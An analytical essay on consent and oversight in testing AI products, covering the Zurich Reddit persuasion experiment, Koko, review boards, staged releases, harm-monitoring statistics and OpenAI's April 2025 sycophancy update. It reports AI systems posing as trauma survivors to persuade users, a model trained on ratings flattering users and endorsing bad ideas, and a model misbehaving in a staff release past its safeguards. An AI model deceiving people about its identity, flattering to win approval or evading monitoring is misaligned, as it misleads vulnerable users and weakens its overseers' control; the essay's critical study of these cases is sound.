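An AI model labelled 43% of the comments as claiming an identity or personal experience for the bot, and 67% as containing either such a claim or a reference to someone else's identity. Both categories are broad. "I work in tech" could count as claiming an identity, and a mention of teenagers could count as a reference to one, so the bots posed as trauma victims in far fewer than 43% of their comments. But a bot has no job or past, so if the labels are right, roughly 650 comments contained a false claim about who was speaking. The archive does not record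 which kind of reply each comment was, so it cannot be used to test whether these claims made the arguments more persuasive.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst considered how she would have reviewed the study. She accepted that a committee may sometimes waive consent, but thought that pretending to be a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category. She admitted that she might not have foreseen that the AI would do this. The researchers said they read each comment, so even without that foresight they could have stopped the experiment when the AI first posed as a rape survivor.

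### Koko and the missing human

Koko, a company that runs an online service where people in distress receive supportive messages from other users, caused a similar outcry two years earlier. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to help provide support to about 4,000 people. Helpers could have the AI draft a reply, then edit it or send it unchanged. Morris wrote that people rated these messages higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times fell by half. But he said the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty". Koko withdrew the feature.

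Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without telling them. Morris replied that he had worded the announcement badly, that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it. The last claim is hard to reconcile with his remark about what happened once people found out, unless he meant that they knew about the feature but had not thought about its implications.

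Koko's case is milder than Zurich's because a real person chose to send each message and the AI did not pose as an abuse survivor. But a helper who opts in to using AI cannot consent for the person who receives the message. If some recipients believed a person had written to them unaided, the high ratings were also of limited use to Koko. They would have measured how much people like AI messages they mistake for human ones, and an honest company could not offer a product that depends on that mistake.

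### Substitutes for asking each person about each test

The Zurich researchers were right that people will respond differently if they are told a reply comes from an AI trying to change their mind. Researchers and companies have several ways to respect people without invalidating a test like this, though each is incomplete.

| Substitute | Wrong it removes | Wrong it leaves | Effect on the test |
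|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in test group | Enrolling people who never agreed | Risk to bystanders, and pressure to join if it is the only way to get a feature | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| General advance consent | Testing people who had no idea it could happen | They do not know which test they are in, and might have refused that one | Hides the details, but may make people wary |
| Notice with opt-out | Secrecy, and keeping people who object | Many will miss the notice, and silence is not agreement | Keeps most users, but the notice may change behaviour |
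| Later debriefing | Leaving people deceived | They had no choice beforehand, and some harm cannot be undone | Leaves behaviour during the test unchanged, but may affect later tests |
| Agreement by a community | Overriding the group's own rules | Members who disagree have no individual choice | Depends on how much the members are told |

Opt-in groups come closest to ordinary consent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three online experiments in which every participant gave informed consent before talking to an AI. But people in such studies discuss politics because researchers ask them to, so their conversations may reveal little about what happens when they use a chatbot for their own purposes.

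In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used general advance consent to make their experiment more realistic. Participants agreed that they might encounter persuasive information, then spent four weeks using the researchers' own chatbot. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income (regular state payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered an opening. This moved their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation in another group.

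This study undermines the claim that hidden persuasion can be studied only on people who have not consented. It tested a slightly different question from the Zurich experiment, because its participants knew they were talking to an AI. They also knew they were in a study, which Velez and colleagues acknowledge may have weakened the effect. But the participants had accepted that they might be persuaded, and the researchers had set up instant alerts for sensitive or unsafe conversations.

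Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, or fewer than one in 1,000. Many of the others probably never opened the email. Those who entered the main experiment were more likely to have voted in 2024 than those invited (83% compared with 73%). The comparison between groups was still fair because the researchers assigned people at random after they had enrolled, but it covered only unusually willing people.

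A company can avoid most of this loss by enrolling everyone and letting them opt out. If 5% of 10 million users opted out, the uncertainty in the result would grow by less than 3%, although the result might not apply to those who had left. OpenAI already lets users opt out of training, so letting them opt out of tests should be practical. The moral objection is that most people leave settings alone, and a company can't take this as agreement to something risky. An opt-out is reasonable for a new page layout but not for a test of whether flattery worsens delusions. The EU's AI Act rightly requires consent before tests of the systems it classes as high-risk.

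### Can a company put it right afterwards?

Debriefing is attractive because it lets a company keep the secret until the test is over, and there is good evidence that it can correct a false belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. In one experiment, an AI that argued for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly six points below its starting level.

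These participants got a detailed correction within the same study. The Reddit users got a general announcement from their moderators, more than a month after the experiment had ended and up to five months after a bot had argued with them. Some had presumably left the forum by then. The fall below the starting point is welcome only because nearly all the theories were false. After a test on political opinions, a correction that overshot would manipulate people a second time, in the opposite direction.

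Debriefing also cannot give people back the choice of whether to take part. Hurst would have let participants remove their data from the study, which would at least have given them control over what happened next, but this would not have helped a rape survivor who had already confided in an invented survivor.

### Who can agree for a community?

Some of the damage on Reddit was to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Individual consent would not have solved this problem, because even if every poster who received a bot's reply had agreed to it, other members would have read the same thread and taken the bot for a person.

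Hurst compares moderators to the head of a school, whom researchers would ask for permission before studying the pupils. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers, especially those who approach them beforehand. They said they would have refused the Zurich experiment, but expecting a refusal does not excuse researchers from asking.

Moderators can know a forum's rules and values better than an ethics committee in another country. But nobody elected them to represent four million people, and they cannot accept a serious risk on behalf of a member who has survived abuse. Researchers should need the moderators' agreement in addition to protections for individual members.

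The company that owns a platform should not always have the same veto as a forum's moderators. Moderators may be protecting the people in the forum, while the company also has a business to protect. Reddit had good reason to object to bots that lied to its users. But if researchers always needed a platform's permission, a company could block a harmless study just because it might reveal something embarrassing about its product.

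## Who reviews a test or launch before it begins

The University of Zurich's ethics committee could only advise the researchers who went on to post AI-written arguments on Reddit. An American review board can refuse a study, and under the Common Rule a university's officials cannot overrule that refusal, though they can turn down a study the board has approved. Technology companies have set up their own reviews, which copy much from review boards but seldom have the same power to refuse a study.

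### How a review board works

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds. They must include at least one scientist, one nonscientist, and one person with no other connection to the institution, even through close family. A member with a stake in a study may answer questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

Suppose researchers want to test whether a chatbot with a warmer voice makes people lonelier. They would send the board their plan, including how they will recruit participants, what participants will do and what the consent form says. The board must find that the plan keeps the risks to participants low, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge. It must also find that the researchers will choose participants fairly, protect their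 privacy and get their consent, unless the board waives consent. Where appropriate, the plan must provide for someone to check the incoming data for signs of harm.

The board can approve the plan, demand changes or refuse it, and it must explain a refusal in writing. A single experienced member can approve many minimal-risk studies, but only the full board can refuse one. If participants suffer unexpected serious harm, the board can suspend or withdraw its approval.

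### Harm that boards do not weigh

Under the federal criteria reproduced in East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval*, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" (for example, effects on public policy) among the risks it considers. This limit matters more for AI than for most medical research.

In the chatbot study, the board should ask whether the warmer voice might make participants dependent on it, but not whether the company will use the results to build a chatbot that millions of people come to depend on. The rule is also lopsided, because the board may count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour but may not count the harm people could do with that knowledge against it.

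The limit has good reasons behind it. If boards could weigh effects on policy, they might block a study of immigration or the minimum wage because they disliked its likely conclusion. A few people at a university also have no special ability to predict what society will do with a result. These reasons are weaker when the company paying for the research plans to apply the results itself, within months, to a product that millions already use.

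The criteria also refer only to risks to subjects, so a board has no clear duty to consider bystanders. Sending ChatGPT's launch to a review board would therefore have achieved less than critics such as Geoffrey Miller might hope. The board could have asked about users who trust a wrong answer about their medicine. But a person the chatbot defames is not a subject, and neither is a teacher whose pupils use it to cheat. The limit on long-range effects does not strictly exclude these harms, because they come from the launch itself rather than from applying what OpenAI learned, but the board has no instruction to look for them.

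### Do review boards work?

There is little good evidence that review boards reach consistent decisions. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues reported submitting one low-risk observational study for review at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 reviewed it in full, and one rejected it as too risky.

In 2009, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented a company and a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens. They submitted a trial of the gel to three commercial review boards. Two refused it, and the third approved it unanimously.

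When Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed the research on American review boards in 2011, they found no study that had measured whether boards protect participants. In 2023 the GAO was still recommending that officials work out how to measure this. It is hard to measure because nobody can count the injuries that would have occurred in studies a board refused, or in studies researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

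Boards can still be useful, and two out of three caught the fake trial. But a company that has to use a board can usually choose which one, and commercial boards get their income from fees paid by the people they review. If one board refuses, the Common Rule doesn't stop the company from paying another.

### OpenAI's trial of chatbots and loneliness

OpenAI has itself used a commercial board, WCG, which approved a trial that the company ran with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which researchers studied how different ways of using ChatGPT affect loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

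The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, one for each combination of three ways of using ChatGPT and three kinds of conversation. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They talked about whatever they liked, about set personal subjects, such as what they were most grateful for, or about set impersonal ones, such as how history shaped modern technology. The researchers asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

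All the participants were adults who gave explicit informed consent to the analysis of their data and conversations. They received $100 for finishing. The researchers gave them details of mental health support in the consent form and after every survey. They also monitored daily use for extremes and found none, with the heaviest user averaging about 28 minutes a day.

People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. This does not show that the extra time caused the loneliness, because participants chose how long to talk. The comparison between voice and text is fairer. For the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice finished 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on a five-point scale than those with text. The difference is small, and the advantages of voice shrank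 among heavy users. Still, a board asked beforehand to pick the riskiest version would probably have picked the engaging voice, so prior review is no substitute for measuring the effects.

### The same company, three kinds of study

In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Jason Phang and colleagues studied ordinary use of ChatGPT. Software searched more than three million conversations for signs of emotional use, and no person read them. OpenAI relied on this to protect users' privacy, and did not give the trial's consent form to the people whose conversations were searched. The researchers also surveyed more than 4,000 users.

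OpenAI could also have studied the engaging voice by giving it to half of ChatGPT's voice users and counting how often they came back. This would have been an ordinary A/B test, which needs neither approval from an outside board nor users' signed consent, and it would not have measured loneliness.

The trial and the analysis of conversations deserve different treatment because the trial changed what people did. About 70% of its participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and many of them now had to talk to it every day. The analysis didn't change anyone's use of ChatGPT, so its main risk was to privacy. Software that keeps conversations away from human readers removes much of that risk, but not all of it, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. A notice with a way to opt out would have taken OpenAI little effort.

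The difference between the trial and the A/B test is much harder to justify. OpenAI could correctly argue that the trial asked more of a typical user, since people in an A/B test have already chosen to talk to the chatbot and nobody tells them to do so daily. But the users most at risk are those who would talk for hours without being asked, and ChatGPT also has teenage users, whom the trial excluded. The researchers would have noticed extreme use in the trial, whereas a company that counts return visits might record it as a success.

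The trial differs legally in that it aimed at general knowledge and had a university partner, but neither fact makes an expressive voice more dangerous. OpenAI got approval and consent and still completed a large randomized comparison, which weakens the claim that outside review would make such research impossible. The university took part in the review, unlike Cornell in Facebook's mood study.

### Calo's proposal and Facebook's panel

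Before most people had heard of the mood study, the law professor Ryan Calo had suggested that companies form internal committees to review their research on consumers. *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), which he called a thought experiment, describes committees of employees with different training. They would check the research against principles set in advance, much as the Belmont Report set principles for medicine. If a committee approved a project, the company might get some protection from regulators.

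Calo's proposed legal protection would give companies a reason to submit projects they could otherwise keep to themselves. It would also give them a reason to appoint lenient reviewers, since the protection is more useful if the committee approves nearly everything. The Obama administration's 2015 draft privacy bill would have partly addressed the problem of lenient reviewers by requiring privacy review boards to get approval from the Federal Trade Commission. Congress never passed the bill, so there are no results to judge.

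Facebook announced its own review system in October 2014. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said that a panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy and policy staff would examine certain projects before they began. These included studies of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, and studies of deeply personal matters, such as emotions. Work with academics would also need further review. The mood study would have qualified on two grounds, since it dealt with emotions and involved academics.

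*Evolving the IRB* (2016), by Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, who worked at Facebook, describes how trained managers could clear simple projects and pass harder ones to the panel. Reviewers considered the benefits to society and to Facebook, the possible harm, the protection of people's information, and whether the study matched people's expectations. The last criterion usefully adds to those in the Common Rule. Much of the anger in 2014 came from users who had not expected Facebook to do such a thing, and a university board has no particular reason to know what Facebook's users expect.

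However, all the reviewers worked for Facebook, and the public has no record of which experiments they rejected. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the panel stopped any harmful ones.

### Stanford's review of harm to society

Stanford University designed its Ethics and Society Review to cover the harms that review boards leave out. Researchers applying to a participating grant programme must describe how their project could harm society, or particular groups within it, and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from several disciplines discusses this with them and may ask for changes. The researchers get no money until they complete the process.

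*Ethics and society review* (Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the review's first year, when it worked with an AI grant programme. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minorities, the choice of people to consult, misuse of the results and unrepresentative data. Of the roughly two dozen researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again.

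This evidence is encouraging but modest. Researchers had reason to be polite about a process that controlled their funding, and changing a design does not necessarily prevent harm. All of them were willing to return, which might even mean that the panel was not very demanding. But asking researchers for a plan, instead of just a prediction, partly answers the complaint that nobody can foresee how society will use new knowledge. A researcher who cannot predict how criminals will use a voice-copying tool can still decide not to publish a version that can copy anyone's voice.

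Companies could adopt the idea fairly easily by holding back a project's computing budget instead of a grant. However, managers who badly wanted the product could presumably release the money anyway.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the test in India

AI companies also review models before release. Microsoft (2023) reports that it and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability levels at which a model would need review before its first release, and reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Each company could be harmed by the other's mistakes, which should have made the board stricter than an internal committee at either one.

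In 2022, however, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing, without the board's approval. When the claim surfaced in June 2024, Microsoft denied releasing the model in Bing without proper testing, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Microsoft soon reversed itself and confirmed to the New York Times that it had run the test without approval.

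Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a later New Yorker investigation, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that users did not know about it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, drawing on a book by Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. He had also told them that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

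Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has since given a similar account under oath, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against the company. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when lawyers asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony is one witness's account of a conversation.

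Microsoft ran the Indian test without waiting for the joint board's decision, so the test does not show that the board had poor judgement. A university that ignores its review board can lose federal research money. The joint board, however, existed only because two companies had agreed to it, and no law penalised either of them for going ahead without its approval.

### OpenAI's reviews in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 assigns a Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, to recommend what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the decisions. Under the Common Rule, by contrast, a university's president cannot approve a study that the review board has turned down.

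OpenAI described a fuller system on 18 November 2026. A model passes from research to staff use and then to outside release, and OpenAI must review both the model and its safeguards before each move, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the model. The advisory group may check these decisions, and the board committee still oversees them.

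The review before staff use is an improvement over a review held only before the public launch. Once employees start using a model for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so it could harm a bystander before any customer has seen it.

OpenAI's reviewers are less independent than its layers of oversight suggest. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, nine of the 11 directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the business it controls. One of the other two, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has chaired the safety committee, which can halt a release under the restructuring that California's and Delaware's attorneys general accepted in 2025. No other company body described here has as strong a power, but the committee would have to be willing to use it against its colleagues.

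In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI also names four outside organisations that are to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI has rules for settling disputes with them and publishing their findings. Assessors with this much access can discover things that a committee reading summaries would miss, but evaluating a model does not in itself give them a veto over it.

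The standard a model has to meet is also unsettled. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power are used to writing them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those fields.

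The priorities of these reviews are almost the reverse of a university board's, which would begin with the risk to individual users, such as a lonely person using the chatbot. OpenAI's most formal assessments deal with catastrophes for society. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It describes its approach to harmful manipulation as at an early stage. OpenAI does test whether new models encourage emotional reliance, a check it added to its standard safety tests after the flattering update of 2025.

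### Comparing the reviewers

| Body | Independence | Scope | Transparency | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University review board | Mostly insiders, with at least one outsider | Risks to participants | Public rules, but decisions usually private | Yes, and officials cannot overrule a refusal |
| Commercial review board | Outside the company, but paid by it | Risks to participants | Public rules, but decisions usually private | Yes, but the company can try another board |
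| Facebook's panel | Employees | Sensitive research on users | Published process, no record of refusals | Only within the company |
| Calo's proposed boards | Employees | Research on consumers | Principles set in advance | Only within the company |
| Stanford's review | Academics from several disciplines | Harm to society | Published evaluation | Can hold up a grant |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board | The two companies | Powerful models before release | Little published | Yes in principle, but Microsoft went ahead without it |
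| OpenAI's release review | Staff, overseen by directors | Mainly severe risks from models | Published test results and some incidents | Yes, and a board committee can halt a release |

Mollen holds that real regulation must be external, mandatory and able to stop the research. None of the company bodies meets all three criteria. Stanford's panel comes closer, but only for researchers who want the grant.

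A committee could limit stricter review to A/B tests that involve emotions, health, deception or teenagers. Facebook's panel already sorted projects by subject in roughly this way. Companies object that no committee could read 20,000 tests a year, but if 1% of them fell into these categories, the committee would have 200 to consider, or about four a week, which is manageable.

This process is weak because the company decides which tests to send for review, and a manager in a hurry can describe a test of emotional dependence as a test of return visits. An outside auditor could check for this with little effort by drawing 100 tests at random from those the company had not sent. If 5% of those tests should have been reviewed, the auditor would have a better than 99% chance of drawing at least one, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

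## Staged release, harm monitoring and the decision to stop

Reviewers have to judge a product before its release, and they can guess wrong, as they might well have done about the expressive voice in OpenAI's trial with MIT. Drug companies face the same problem, so they test a new medicine on a few people and then on more, while someone monitors for harm and has the authority to stop the trial. AI companies have copied the gradual expansion, but not always the monitoring or the authority to stop.

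### The phases of a drug trial

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human testing before it goes on sale. The phases usually follow one another, though the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation* allows them to overlap. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to people for the first time, typically 20 to 80 of them, and closely monitor how the body processes it and which side effects appear at which dose. In phase 2, they give it to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they give it to 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years to test whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

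According to the FDA, most of the safety data come from phase 3 because the smaller, earlier studies can miss less common side effects. About a third of drugs get through phase 2, and 25–30% of those get through phase 3, so a drug that enters phase 2 has at best about a one in ten chance of getting through both.

Before a phase 3 trial starts, the researchers write down the main outcome they will judge the drug by and how many patients they need. Suppose they name headaches as the main outcome for a migraine drug, and the drug does nothing for headaches, but the patients who take it happen to sleep better. The researchers cannot present the trial as a success.

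The company decides whether to begin the next phase, but the FDA can stop it by imposing a "clinical hold", and only the FDA can allow the drug on to the market. The FDA's *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3*, a record of how the agency wrote these rules, discusses the power to place a hold on a phase 2 or 3 study whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Some commenters wanted to remove this power. Another wanted to extend it to phase 1, arguing that nobody can assess a study's safety without assessing its science. This argument has merit, because a badly designed study exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge.

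### GPT-2 and two limited releases of 2026

OpenAI staged the 2019 release of its language model GPT-2 by model size, not by number of users. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, for fear that people would use that version to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the largest in November. Anyone could download each version, so even the first stage exposed the whole public to whatever that version could do. OpenAI could not recall a model once people had copied it.

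The staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers time to study the model. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the largest version's text about 95% of the time. By November 2019 OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it had not announced beforehand how much misuse would make it stop, so it is hard to say what finding would have prevented the last stage. By then OpenAI only partly controlled whether the public could use such a model, because two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the largest version in August.

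Companies now more often limit who can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, mainly so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. This was a sensible precaution, but its main purpose differed from that of a phase 1 trial, in which researchers give a drug to a few people to find out whether it is safe to give it to more.

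In a limited release, OpenAI gave its own staff a model that worked alone for long periods. This came closer to a trial because OpenAI paused access when the model misbehaved. It restored access after judging that the misbehaviour its new safeguards missed was minor. Before testing the safeguards, researchers in a trial would have had to write down how much misbehaviour they would accept.

| Stage | Question | Who is exposed | Outcome fixed in advance | Who decides what happens next |
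|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, phase 1 | How does the body handle it, and at what dose is it safe? | 20–80 volunteers or patients | Yes, mainly side effects | The company, unless the FDA imposes a hold |
| Drug, phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred patients | Yes | The company, unless the FDA imposes a hold |
| Drug, phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 300–3,000 patients | Yes | The FDA |
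| GPT-2, 2019 | Will people misuse it? | Anyone who meets its writing | No public threshold | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Which flaws can defenders repair first? | Users of the software it examines | No, the aim was a head start | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | How does it fail in real work? | Staff, and outsiders it can reach online | OpenAI judged the results afterwards | OpenAI |

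### Data monitoring committees

A trial's own researchers are badly placed to judge whether it should stop. They usually believe in the treatment, and in a blinded trial they cannot compare the groups because they do not know which patients are getting it. Large trials of serious illnesses therefore usually have a data monitoring committee. Its members, typically doctors and at least one statistician, all with no stake in the result, compare the groups as the data accumulate. They can recommend that the company or agency running the trial continue it, change it or stop it.

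In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. In April 1989 its monitoring committee recommended stopping two of the drugs. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so they would have looked successful in a trial that measured only heartbeats.

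Committees cannot stop a trial the first time a result looks significant. If researchers test the data five times at the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 14% chance of finding a difference at least once when none exists. Statisticians therefore fix a stopping rule in advance that requires much stronger evidence early in the trial. Under one common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a trial with five equally spaced analyses stops at the first only if the z-score exceeds 4.56, a result that chance would produce about five times in a million. The threshold falls to 2.04 by the last analysis, close to the usual 1.96.

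Trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for success, because a false alarm does less harm than more deaths would. The committee can also depart from the stopping rule. If three patients suffer the same unusual liver failure, for example, it can act without waiting for a statistical test.

Company software already applies a kind of stopping rule when it withdraws a change that causes crashes. But the product's managers choose what the software measures, and they also interpret any result it has no rule for.

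### No cases among how many users?

Early stages miss rare harms because they include too few users. If a product harms a fraction *p* of its users, the chance that a test on *n* users produces no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a test finds no cases, setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate of harm that is still plausible, with 95% confidence. That rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

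If none of the 3,000 people in a phase 3 trial has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. A chatbot company that sees no cases of a harm among 100,000 testers can rule out rates above 3 in 100,000. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week, so a rate of 3 in 100,000 would affect 24,000 of them.

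The calculation also assumes that the company would recognise a case of harm. But nobody examines the mental health of everyone in an A/B test the way a drug trial can test every participant's liver.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people. It also estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and some people are in both groups.

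To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of different kinds of distress, had outside clinicians check the guides, and used them to identify real user conversations that showed those signs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the data as a statistical sample taken after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025.

The 0.07% figure does not measure how many users are ill, let alone how many ChatGPT has made ill. Someone who is already manic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the mania, and OpenAI had no comparison group of similar people without a chatbot. OpenAI also warned that a system sensitive enough to catch most cases of something so rare will raise false alarms, and that its estimates might change substantially.

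False alarms can easily outnumber correct flags. Suppose only 0.02% of users are in an emergency, and the system catches 90% of them but also flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would then flag about 0.068% of users, almost exactly OpenAI's figure, and nearly three-quarters of them would be false alarms. The system could also miss real cases, because a person who has become convinced that they have made a world-changing discovery may sound like any other enthusiast.

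### How large a test would need to be

Suppose nonetheless that 0.07% is the normal rate, and that a new version of a chatbot raises it by half, to 0.105%. If everyone at ChatGPT's 2025 scale got the new version, another 280,000 people a week would show these signs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level, the company would need this many users in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0007 × 0.9993 + 0.00105 × 0.99895) / 0.00035² ≈ 112,000.

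The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, and 0.00035 is the difference between the two rates. The company would expect about 78 cases in one group and 118 in the other. With 10,000 users in each group, it would expect 7 cases against 10 or 11 and have only about a 13% chance of noticing the difference.

A small company may not be able to find 224,000 testers, but that is fewer than three in every 10,000 of OpenAI's weekly users. False alarms make a rise in emergencies harder to detect, because they occur in both groups and shrink the relative difference between them. In the example above, if real emergencies rose by half, from 0.02% to 0.03%, the share of users flagged would rise only from 0.068% to 0.077%, and detecting that would take about 1.4 million people in each group. OpenAI could also run a test of that size if it chose to.

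More people can be harmed while a company waits for statistical proof. In the first calculation, about 39 more people in the test would have shown signs of psychosis or mania by the time the company could be reasonably sure. Unlike a drug company, a chatbot company can often read how the harm came about. If the chatbot tells a frightened user that strangers really are stealing their thoughts, that one transcript is reason enough to investigate.

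### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI was trying to improve ChatGPT with the April update that made it flatter users. GPT-4o was then the default model, and OpenAI had given it five major updates since May 2024. In the last stages of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI initially concluded that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal limiting flattery.

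OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and that it made them more likely to return the next day. OpenAI's tests before release also had good results, but none measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

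Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the New York Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but in that case the company had a clearer warning than its explanation suggests.

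OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than the testers' judgment when it decided to release the new version, and later called this the wrong decision. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

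That version, from late March, was known internally as GG. OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by reverting to an even earlier version. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

GG may have done more damage than HH because people used it for much longer. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. One was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before HH came out, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents have sued OpenAI. Cases gathered by journalists cannot show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened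 without a chatbot, but they show that the crises were not confined to four days in April.

### Which safeguards would have caught it?

OpenAI would probably have caught HH if it had decided in advance which harm to measure. It could have shown each version a set of bad business plans and paranoid theories, counted how often it endorsed them, and looked for the same behavior in the A/B test. This safeguard works only for harms that someone has anticipated, and OpenAI had anticipated this one. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the New York Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

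A larger test would not have helped by itself. If OpenAI had given HH to ten times as many people but still counted only approval and return visits, it would have been even more confident that users liked it.

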